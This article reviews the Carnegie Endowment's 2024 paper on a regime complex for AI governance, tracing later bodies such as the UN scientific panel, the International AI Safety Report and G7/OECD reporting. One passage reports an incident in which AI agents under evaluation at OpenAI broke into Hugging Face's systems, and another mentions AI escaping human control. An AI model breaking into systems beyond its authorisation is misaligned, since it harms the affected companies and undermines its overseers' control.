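# The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 Paper on a Regime Complex for Global AI Governance

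## What the paper argues and what a regime complex is

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* is a working paper on the international institutions that might govern artificial intelligence (AI). Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, which published it on 21 March 2024. Klein and Patrick expected several overlapping institutions to share the work of governing AI, rather than a single world body taking charge, and they thought this arrangement suited the technology. Scholars of international relations call it a regime complex.

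### Origins

The paper responds to a proposal from three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2023 they called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", an international authority over the most capable AI systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully and inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea in June 2023, and over the following months other writers proposed AI bodies modelled on the UN's climate science panel or its civil aviation agency.

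By March 2024, Klein and Patrick judged that the search for a single institution had faded. Much of their evidence came from the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of thirty-nine experts appointed by Guterres, which released an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023. Guterres had endorsed a single agency six months earlier, but the experts assumed there would be more than one institution and left open whether these would be separate or form a network. They wanted national regulations to converge, poorer countries to get computing power and data, and somebody to watch for systemic risks as financial regulators do. They also conceded that the UN could not govern AI alone and should not try.

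Klein and Patrick saw three gaps in this discussion. Few analysts had described the coming arrangement as a regime complex or worked out what that would imply. Many had proposed copying an institution from another field but seldom examined whether the two fields were similar enough. And few had asked how rivalry between great powers would limit what arrangements are possible. Klein and Patrick divided the problem into four functions: building scientific understanding of AI, setting standards and harmonising national regulation, sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, and promoting collective security against dangerous uses of AI and against AI itself.

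### What the term means

In political science, a regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in some area. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions that deal with one subject, none of which has authority over the others. Klein and Patrick call it a "collage" of arrangements that facilitate cooperation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define it more strictly as at least three regimes with overlapping membership whose interactions may cause problems. The first definition includes cooperation and the second includes friction, but whether the institutions governing AI produce either is an empirical question.

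Climate change is Klein and Patrick's main example. Governments negotiate under treaties, chiefly the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science. Money comes through the Green Climate Fund, the Global Environment Facility, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and regional development banks. UN agencies such as the World Meteorological Organization run their own programmes, and clubs of states such as the G20 group of large economies meet separately. Cities cooperate through the C40 coalition, and financial firms through the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero.

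Nobody directs the whole, and its parts have at times worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol helped repair the ozone layer but also added to global warming, because it encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues recount that governments resolved this conflict only with the Kigali Amendment, almost three decades later.

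### Reasons for many bodies, and the costs

Klein and Patrick give three reasons for thinking that a regime complex suits AI. One is division of labour, since governments need to do very different jobs at the same time: understand the science, widen access to the technology and regulate its military use. This is a good argument against a single institution that does everything, but a weaker one against a strong institution with a single job, which could be part of a regime complex. Cihon and colleagues point out that a central body could cover only high-risk uses of AI, or only the computing hardware that AI depends on.

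Governments can also choose the members to fit the issue. Some questions call for the universal membership of the UN. Others may be manageable only in a small coalition whose members share values, have the relevant technology or can move faster. Because companies build most advanced AI, some questions need a multistakeholder body, which gives companies and civil society groups a formal role alongside governments.

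The remaining reason is that states can begin without a treaty. They can issue declarations and promote norms first, and international organisations can absorb these later. Treaties are slow. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. But voluntary agreements on AI have a poor record too. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that fewer than a quarter of them had since worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice, and that the rest faced no consequences.

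Klein and Patrick admit that without an authoritative institution, or even a coordinator, the various initiatives can duplicate one another or leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. They propose that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. This may not achieve much, because by their own account the G7 group of rich democracies, UNESCO, the G20, China's foreign ministry and others had already endorsed much the same list of adjectives ("trustworthy", "human-centered", "fair") while domestic rules were diverging.

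The other drawback is forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the answer it wants, or founds a rival one. Klein and Patrick think this is especially common between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China. They accept that policymakers cannot end this competition, but propose reducing it by widening participation on some issues. They praise the United Kingdom for inviting China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), China joined the declaration from that summit but not the one from the next summit, in Seoul. China's absence from one declaration is weak evidence, but it suggests that inviting a country does not secure its lasting cooperation.

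### The debate over centralisation

Scholars were debating whether one body or many should govern an issue long before AI, mostly over trade and the environment. Cihon and colleagues reviewed that history to see what it suggests for AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), and environmental policy is much less so.

A central body has more power than a set of separate ones. The WTO made equal treatment of all members a basic rule, and it has enough authority that drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Taking part in one body also takes fewer resources than taking part in many. Hundreds of environmental agreements have separate meetings, reports and secretariats, which burden poorer states and civil society groups most. This creates a difficulty for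 Klein and Patrick, who want a regime complex with wide participation.

But central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, nineteen countries agreed on a round of tariff cuts in eight months, whereas the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and involved 125 parties, took ninety-one months. Talks tend to drag when a few states have far more at stake in a technology than the rest, or when companies know much more about it than governments, and both are true of AI. Once a central institution exists, it can be hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its procedures in the 1990s. Such an institution must also choose between broader membership and stricter rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement settled for few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

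Forum shopping has had both good and bad results, though Klein and Patrick list it only as a drawback. Rich countries used it to move intellectual property rules into the WTO over the protests of developing countries, but a change of forum also produced the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines. The record on coordination is also mixed. Separate trade agreements eventually combined into the WTO without anyone imposing it at the start, but this took decades.

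Cihon and colleagues took neither side. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and warned that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse. In the meantime, they recommended monitoring whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies take steps to coordinate, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps. For this they suggested surveys of experts, analysis of the links between institutions, and automated comparison of the institutions' texts.

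Roberts and colleagues, writing at almost the same time as Klein and Patrick, argued that AI already had a weak regime complex. A few institutions built on each other's work, but most worked in isolation. This isolation is sometimes harmless, since diplomats who negotiate over autonomous weapons have little need of the engineers who write risk standards for businesses. It does harm in other areas. For example, four separate standards organisations were active on AI, so companies could choose among them. China also did not belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum launched in 2020, and no Chinese company belonged to the main industry partnership. Roberts and colleagues took these absences as a sign that two separate systems were forming.

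They still prefer strengthening this arrangement to building a central agency. They judge the options by political legitimacy, meaning whether an arrangement helps states and others coordinate to mutual benefit and whether it makes decisions democratically. A new UN agency would have a stronger mandate from states, while a regime complex could include a wider range of people, provided that civil society groups can afford to attend. They choose the regime complex because they consider it more feasible, citing climate policy, where governments turned to decentralised action after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed. They concede that AI differs from climate because it is more bound up with values and with competition between states. Their first priorities are better information-sharing, aligned goals and ways of resolving conflicts between existing bodies. New institutions are a secondary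 priority because each one risks scattering authority further.

A more confident defence came from the Brookings Institution in February 2025. Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, a network of networks in which traffic can take another path when one fails. On this view, duplication is useful because it protects against the failure of any single body and lets governments see which of several approaches works. Their best example begins with the G7, which took up AI in 2016 and passed it to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The OECD's 2019 principles then informed those of the G20. In 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, about fifty other governments supported it, and the OECD developed a way for companies to report how they were applying it.

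Ideas clearly travel between institutions with nobody in charge, but the comparison with the internet is shakier. A message arrives unchanged when it takes a different route, whereas a rule written by a second institution may contradict the first. The G7 example mostly shows that voluntary texts can be produced quickly, not that anyone complies with them. (Brookings discloses that Meta and Microsoft, both AI developers, are among its donors, and states that donations do not influence its findings.) Klein and Patrick treat cyberspace as a cautionary tale because discord among major powers fragmented its governance. Both readings are probably right about different issues. Everyone gains from compatible domain names, and a loose set of organisations has managed those well. Governments are divided over cybercrime and cyberwarfare, and similarly loose arrangements have produced little agreement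 on them.

### Debts to earlier surveys

The Carnegie paper's four functions largely regroup existing work. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) identified eight functions, from safety research to control over inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four model institutions. They thank Stewart Patrick in their acknowledgements, and the Carnegie paper cites them. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. The categories match roughly as follows.

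| Carnegie function | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building |
| Standards and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus and norms; coordination of policy |
| Sharing of benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits or access |
| Collective security | Advanced AI Governance Organization (monitoring, control of inputs) | Enforcement of restrictions; emergency response |

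The table has no row for joint research because Klein and Patrick don't treat it as a separate function. They discuss it partly under science and partly under benefits. Both surveys do treat it separately, and Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would gather leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Klein and Patrick also separate security from ordinary standard-setting, which Ho and colleagues had placed in one organisation. This split makes political sense because states that will cooperate on technical compatibility may refuse to discuss weapons.

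Two of the three gaps that Klein and Patrick set out to fill were narrower than they suggest. Cihon and colleagues had analysed AI governance as a regime complex four years earlier, and Maas and Villalobos had listed criticisms of each of their seven models. Klein and Patrick mostly added a position on questions the surveys had left open. Ho and colleagues did not say whether new or existing bodies should do the work, and Maas and Villalobos did not say whether a new body should be centralised. Klein and Patrick favoured several bodies, most of them existing institutions with wider mandates, and they considered at each step what was feasible given competition between the United States and China.

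### A forecast and a judgement

Klein and Patrick predict that a regime complex for AI will emerge, and they judge that this is a good way to govern AI. They tend not to separate the two claims, as when they write that AI's complexity, the number of actors and the geopolitical situation "necessitate" multiple institutions.

This was a fairly safe forecast. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues found AI governance fragmented and expected it to stay that way, and by early 2024 Roberts and colleagues were already describing a regime complex. In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues added a network of national AI safety institutes, a Council of Europe treaty on AI, and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that started the process of creating a new scientific panel.

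None of this bears much on the judgement. If Washington and Beijing cannot agree on a single agency, that helps to explain why there are many bodies, but the same disagreement may also keep those bodies from achieving anything. The judgement needs evidence about results, and the three questions that Cihon and colleagues proposed are a reasonable place to look for it. There is some evidence of coordination, since the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD, whose members and experts overlapped, formed an integrated partnership in 2024. The evidence on conflict is less encouraging, since Roberts and colleagues saw separate Chinese and Western systems forming. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues also named two gaps that no international law clearly covered, AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

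## Choosing bodies to assess the science and set standards

Klein and Patrick expected scientific assessment to be the first of the four functions to get an institution, because it is more technical than political. They thought common standards would take longer and that some countries would adopt stricter ones than others. Both forecasts have held up fairly well, although the UN's scientific panel on AI turned out quite different from the climate panel that inspired it.

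### The climate panel as a model

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member states and does no research of its own. For each report, it elects a bureau of scientists, who choose the authors. The authors are volunteers who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their country or employer, and they base their chapters on the published literature. Outside experts can register to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments both comment on the second, and governments send in their last edits before meeting to approve the report. At that meeting, government representatives go through the summary for policymakers line by line (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*).

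A government that has approved every line of a report cannot easily disown its findings later. The IPCC also avoids telling countries what to do, and Klein and Patrick think the same neutrality would make an AI panel less contentious. Governments regulate AI in very different ways, and few people trust the major powers or the technology companies. Researchers also don't yet agree enough about AI's effects for a panel to recommend policies. But seeking every government's consent has a drawback. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise.

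The bigger difficulty is that a full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, by Klein and Patrick's count. If governments had begun one when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they would receive the report between late 2028 and late 2029. The UN's panel on AI estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Even at the slower rate, complexity would double about ten times in six years, so AI could do tasks more than a thousand times as complex at the end of the cycle as at the start. Authors can revise their drafts during the cycle, but not while governments are approving the final text. An annual report is much better, though at the same rates tasks would still become three to eight times as complex between editions.

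Klein and Patrick propose several ways to speed up scientific assessment. Separate panels could each cover one part of the subject, as three panels do under the Montreal Protocol. A body could watch for new dangers and warn governments at once, as the Financial Stability Board does for the global financial system. The assessment body could also run a clearinghouse, a public register of new developments in civilian AI research, to cover the time between reports. Countries already share information on genetically modified organisms this way under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety.

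The paper leaves the role of companies open. An assessment body would need standing agreements with AI developers to examine their latest models, and would probably need some of their staff as authors. But governments may use the body's reports to decide how to regulate those companies, which is a reason not to let companies oversee it. The IPCC lets industry scientists write and review chapters, but only governments approve the report. The comparison is limited, however, because climate scientists don't depend on oil companies for most of their data.

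### Two scientific reports

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a report on the science of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit six months later, and the project became the International AI Safety Report. Its contributors soon found a yearly edition too slow, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued an update on AI's capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in October 2025, and Bengio and colleagues issued another on safeguards in November. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026.

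Governments have little control over the text of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Countries, including China, and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel provided "technical feedback only" (Bengio, 2026). The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

Klein and Patrick thought governments would probably turn this temporary effort into a permanent institution. Instead, the UN General Assembly created a second body alongside it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel forty members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The panel's mandate excludes military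 AI. Each year it must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter briefs on particular themes.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. In September the Panel issued its first brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next annual report is due in May 2027.

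The Panel is much faster than the IPCC mainly because governments don't approve what it writes. The press release for the September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings either. It also warns that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", wording that would have been hard to get through the IPCC's line-by-line approval by 195 governments.

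Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts the dispute over this independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke warns that scientists lose credibility if governments interfere, but that governments may ignore scientists who work in isolation from them.

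Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to do nearly the opposite. They argued that no single process could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted, so they recommended two. The UN would produce a slower report on a wide range of AI issues, with heavy involvement from governments, and independent scientists would write a quick annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Instead, there are now two annual reports, both controlled by independent scientists, and Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other. The reports complement each other in scope, because the Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on its risks. But neither process has governments negotiate a shared account of the evidence, which Pouget and colleagues considered valuable in itself.

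The UN Panel has adopted parts of Klein and Patrick's advice. It may form working groups, and its briefs partly serve as horizon scanning. The resolution does not provide for a clearinghouse, and it asks the Panel to analyse existing research without giving it a right to information from companies. The Safety Report began with a similar limit, since its interim edition relied on published sources and could not use proprietary data. Both the Panel and the Safety Report can therefore assess public information quickly, but companies still decide how much of their own information to make public.

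Industry may also have influence in other ways. Four of the Panel's forty members work mainly at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it did not settle how the Panel should write its rules of procedure. The IPCC's member states decide theirs together. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, but a body without government approval depends heavily on its reputation for independence.

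Staying neutral on policy has also proved difficult. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's preliminary report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio argues that the Panel made a political choice while trying to avoid one, because laws that borrow the definition may hold developers less accountable. The objection to the definition is fair, although Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

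### Aviation and shipping

Proposals for a standards body often start from two UN agencies: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which has 175. Both write technical rules and audit governments rather than companies. ICAO checks whether a country has put ICAO standards into law and can supervise its own airlines. It publishes the results of safety audits but shares those of security audits only with member states. The IMO runs similar audits, which became compulsory in 2016.

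Neither agency can do much to a country that fails to meet its standards. ICAO's members can suspend a state's voting power and, in principle, seek UN sanctions, while the IMO has no way to settle disputes. Trager, Harack and colleagues explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that the agencies' standards have force mainly because national authorities control access to valuable markets. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain vessels from a country that breaks key IMO standards.

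Klein and Patrick doubt that governments could copy this for AI, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a single industry. A standard for medical diagnosis has little in common with one for air traffic control. They would rather existing bodies learn about AI and write rules for their own fields, as the World Health Organization has begun to do. The International Organization for Standardization, which brings together 170 national standards bodies, can set technical standards that apply across fields.

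They also object that ICAO and the IMO belong to governments, whereas companies dominate AI. The International Labour Organization is an alternative, since each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to its conference. This objection is probably their weakest, because a government body can consult industry without giving it a vote. ICAO's technical panels, for example, draw on industry experts.

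The political objection is more serious. Both agencies rest on treaties that nearly every country has joined, and rivalry between the West, China and Russia makes another such treaty unlikely. Even if governments agreed on one, the US Senate might not ratify it. Klein and Patrick therefore expected the UN to set minimum standards and smaller groups of like-minded countries to go further.

### Turning a club's rules into pressure on outsiders

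The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a small group of countries can influence others without a treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It sets standards, then assesses whether countries have suitable laws and enforce them. Countries with weak controls go on a public "grey" or "black" list. Private banks tend to reduce their business with blacklisted countries, so governments have a financial reason to adopt the standards. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have since accepted them.

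Klein and Patrick suggest that a similar body could rate countries on AI and discourage companies from operating or investing where standards are low. But while a bank takes on risk when it deals with a blacklisted country, an AI company might find lax rules attractive because they save it money. A list would therefore need to carry some other penalty. Klein and Patrick also worry that rival groups such as the BRICS, which include China and Russia, could respond with their own lists, and that poorer countries would see the effort as rich countries imposing their rules. They advise Western governments to write the standards with democracies such as India.

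Trager and colleagues supply the missing penalty by combining FATF's method with the market bans of aviation. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not firms. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI powerful enough to threaten public safety, and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. One version would require a country to license three things:

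- training and releasing any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ computing operations to train, a threshold that regulators would revise over time
- the companies that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms

Countries in the scheme would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In the strongest version, a country must adopt these bans to keep its own certificate. International agreements are usually weakened because each member would like another to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this scheme, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it.

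This design answers some of Klein and Patrick's doubts. It covers only the most powerful civilian models instead of every use of AI, and a few countries could start it through their own trade laws without a treaty. National regulators would deal with companies, so a government would not have to admit foreign inspectors who might steal its industry's secrets. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties are more likely to work when trade measures back them.

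The scheme also has weaknesses. Customs officers can stop a shipment more easily than they can trace which model produced a piece of software, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to handle this. They also warn that the strongest version of the scheme could unravel if one key market left. Above all, the scheme depends on countries having rules for it to certify. Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI countries would soon license and regulate advanced models. They wanted a global summit to lead to an agreed structure within six months, but governments have not created the organisation.

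### Standards at several speeds

Governments have built looser arrangements since 2024. Klein and Patrick had suggested that the G7 create a body to assess how countries implement its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. The G7 settled for the OECD's reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025. Companies can volunteer to answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The answers make companies easier to compare, but they are self-reported and don't establish that anyone follows the code.

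The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with forty-six member states, went further and adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Its members and observers had disagreed over whether the treaty should apply to private companies. Under the compromise they reached, governments must apply the treaty's principles to public authorities but may choose how to address risks from the private sector. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign, in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members. It complements the Hiroshima scheme because it sets duties for governments, while the scheme collects information from companies.

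Progress at the UN is slower and membership wider, as Klein and Patrick predicted. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the scientific panel. Governments, companies and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year to compare approaches, and the Panel presents its annual report to them. The first Dialogue was in Geneva in July 2026. It cannot make rules, and its co-chairs write only a summary. The second, in New York in May 2027, could achieve more because its co-chairs must consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. But the arrangement is fragile, because the General Assembly may reconsider the mandates of the Dialogue and the Panel in the session that begins in September 2027.

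In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI. The UN Dialogue already deals with both subjects, so the two would compete for the same governments' attention. If Chinese leadership keeps Western countries away, the organisation could become the kind of rival coalition that Klein and Patrick feared. It could still complement the UN if it only provided training and technology to poorer members and left the rules to the Dialogue.

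Britain's plan is the newest. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published in November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 has an advantage over the Dialogue and the G7 because it includes both the United States and China and is small enough to negotiate a text. But the Dialogue's agenda also includes human oversight, and its co-chairs will seek common understandings in the same year. The two efforts would help each other if the G20 passed its text to the UN as a draft. Otherwise, having two sets of principles would invite forum shopping.

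The independent checks are the most ambitious part, since neither the Hiroshima scheme nor the UN Dialogue includes any. They would also need national regulators with the power to carry them out. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Trager and colleagues had instead expected the leading countries to regulate AI at home first, then harmonise their rules and set up an international body to certify them.

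## Choosing bodies to share AI's benefits and limit dangerous uses

Sharing AI models, computing power, data and training with poorer countries can also help people who would use them to design weapons or attack computer networks. Klein and Patrick acknowledge this conflict between benefit sharing and collective security. They expected benefit sharing to be fraught and agreement on security to be the most difficult of all.

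### Vaccines and nuclear fuel

The two main models for benefit sharing differ in what recipients must promise in return. One comes from global health, where the Gates Foundation, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank founded Gavi in 2000 to expand vaccination in low-income countries. Gavi negotiates prices with manufacturers and shares costs with governments, and its advance funding commitments kept the malaria vaccine in production. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, pays for plans that countries draw up themselves and existing health bodies carry out. A similar fund for AI would let one government spend its share on data collection and another on computing power. It could also pay for applications that poor countries need but companies have little commercial reason to build.

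The other model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Article IV gives every party an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to share equipment, materials and information, taking into account the needs of developing countries. In return, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. The agency also keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium for members that cannot get it elsewhere, if safeguards are in place.

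Neither vaccine sharing nor the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a good model for sharing AI. Vaccines are hard to misuse, but software that helps one chemist find a drug may help another find a poison, so donors will probably want some safeguards. Safeguards as strict as the NPT's would be hard to justify, because nuclear material has a much clearer link to a catastrophic weapon than AI does. Klein and Patrick expected a compromise with moderate conditions.

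### A health service that needs computing power

Suppose a low-income country wants computing power to run AI that reads chest X-rays in clinics without a radiologist. Under the health model, its health ministry would consult hospitals, patients' groups and local companies, then send the fund a plan and a budget. If the fund approved, the ministry would buy computing time, perhaps at a price the fund had negotiated for several countries at once. The ministry would presumably have to account for the money, but it would make no promises about the country's other AI.

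Under the NPT model, the government would first adopt safety standards, agree not to use the computing power for purposes such as writing malware or designing pathogens, and let someone check that it complied. Compliance is hard to check because a chip that reads X-rays can be switched to another use without looking any different, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium. One solution, modelled on the fuel bank, is to provide computing time in the supplier's own data centre instead of shipping chips. The supplier could then see roughly how much computing the country used and cut it off if it broke the rules. But the clinics would depend on a foreign supplier's goodwill, and patients' scans might have to leave the country.

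A rival supplier might offer the same computing power without conditions. The NPT largely avoided this problem, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and countries had no alternative provider. China presents its development finance as free of political conditions, and Klein and Patrick warn that strict Western conditions could drive countries towards China. A country could also accept both offers, using the computers that come with conditions for its clinics and the others for purposes those conditions prohibit.

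This objection is strong against broad conditions but weaker against narrow ones. China has its own reasons to fear engineered pathogens, so both suppliers might insist on a short list of forbidden uses even while disagreeing about democracy and human rights. Klein and Patrick, though, doubted that Washington and Beijing could agree even on which uses are destabilising. Dropping the human rights conditions would also have a drawback, because Chinese AI surveillance technology is already spreading abroad.

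### Paying for data

Developers often train models on data from rich countries, so even with computing power, the clinics may get less accurate X-ray readings if a model has no data from their area. Companies can fix this by collecting more data in poorer countries, but they may then keep most of the profit. Klein and Patrick call the process "inherently extractive", even when the product serves local people better.

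They suggest the Nagoya Protocol as a precedent. This agreement, in force since 2014, covers genetic resources, such as plants a drug company might want to study, and traditional knowledge about them. A company needs informed consent and a permit before it takes a sample, and it must share the benefits through royalties, knowledge or technology. In the example, a developer that wanted the clinics' scans would apply for a permit, and the country might ask for free use of the finished model in return.

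The Convention on Biological Diversity, which the protocol supplements, treats natural resources as belonging to the state. Governments do not agree that data have the same status, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Medical scans concern individual patients, who may get nothing from a royalty paid to a ministry. It is also harder to show that a model was trained on particular scans than that a drug came from a particular plant. A permit system would probably work best for large collections that a company cannot get elsewhere, and worst for text and images already on the internet.

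### What donors have funded

Donors have mostly paid for access through separate programmes. When Klein and Patrick wrote, the leading example was the AI for Development Programme, through which the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and the Gates Foundation committed $100 million to projects across Africa. The programme falls between the two models because it funds local expertise and computing power but also helps governments write rules for safe AI.

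Klein and Patrick wanted the leading AI countries to commit formally, in the Global Digital Compact, to sharing AI's benefits. The compact that UN members adopted in September 2024 only asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options for building AI capacity. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. That is four times the size of the African programme, but the money is not reserved for poor countries.

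None of these pools money and negotiates prices for many countries, as Gavi does for vaccines, or offers the general right of access that Article IV provides. The forecast that benefit sharing would be fraught therefore looks about right, although it was a loose one, since almost any negotiation over money and technology is fraught. Klein and Patrick also predicted that rivalry between the West and China would give poorer countries leverage. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which would offer them help with access, fits that prediction, but the proposal has not yet given them computing power. About 2.6 billion people had no internet connection in early 2024, so many clinics would have to buy a connection first.

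### Hotlines and codes of conduct

Besides autonomous weapons, Klein and Patrick worried that AI could make biological, chemical and cyber weapons easier to build, that competition between major powers could lead to war by miscalculation, and that AI itself might escape human control. They were left with looser arrangements because they thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons was unrealistic, given that the United States and other military powers resisted limits, and they doubted that governments would soon agree to inspections like the IAEA's.

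A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. The best-known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Others include letting foreign officers watch military exercises and exchanging information on budgets and weapons programmes. For AI, governments could share methods of testing, tell each other where they have deployed AI-enabled systems, or explain how an autonomous system will behave and how much it can do without a person. They could also adopt codes of conduct for using AI in particular areas, such as nuclear weapons or cyberspace.

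These measures are voluntary and bind nobody. During the Cold War, they accompanied negotiations on nuclear arms control, which set limits that the measures alone did not. Klein and Patrick propose them for AI mostly because such negotiations are unlikely. A hotline can still prevent a mistake, but it will not stop a government from deliberately building something dangerous.

### Export control clubs

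Countries that make a dangerous technology can agree to limit who they sell it to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has forty-eight members, has coordinated exports of nuclear materials and equipment since 1975. Since 1996, the forty-two members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have done the same for conventional arms and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Both are voluntary. Members agree on common lists or guidelines, exchange information about sales, and leave enforcement to national governments.

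AI chips look suited to this approach because five economies (the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) design and produce over 90 percent of them. But China is both a producer and the main target. Klein and Patrick saw no easy way for Western governments to deny China technology while encouraging it to behave responsibly, and they feared it would respond by forming its own alliances. The Wassenaar Arrangement is awkward for Western governments to use because Russia is a member and China is not. Models and algorithms are also much harder to control than hardware, and any club would need to find out who uses them and how.

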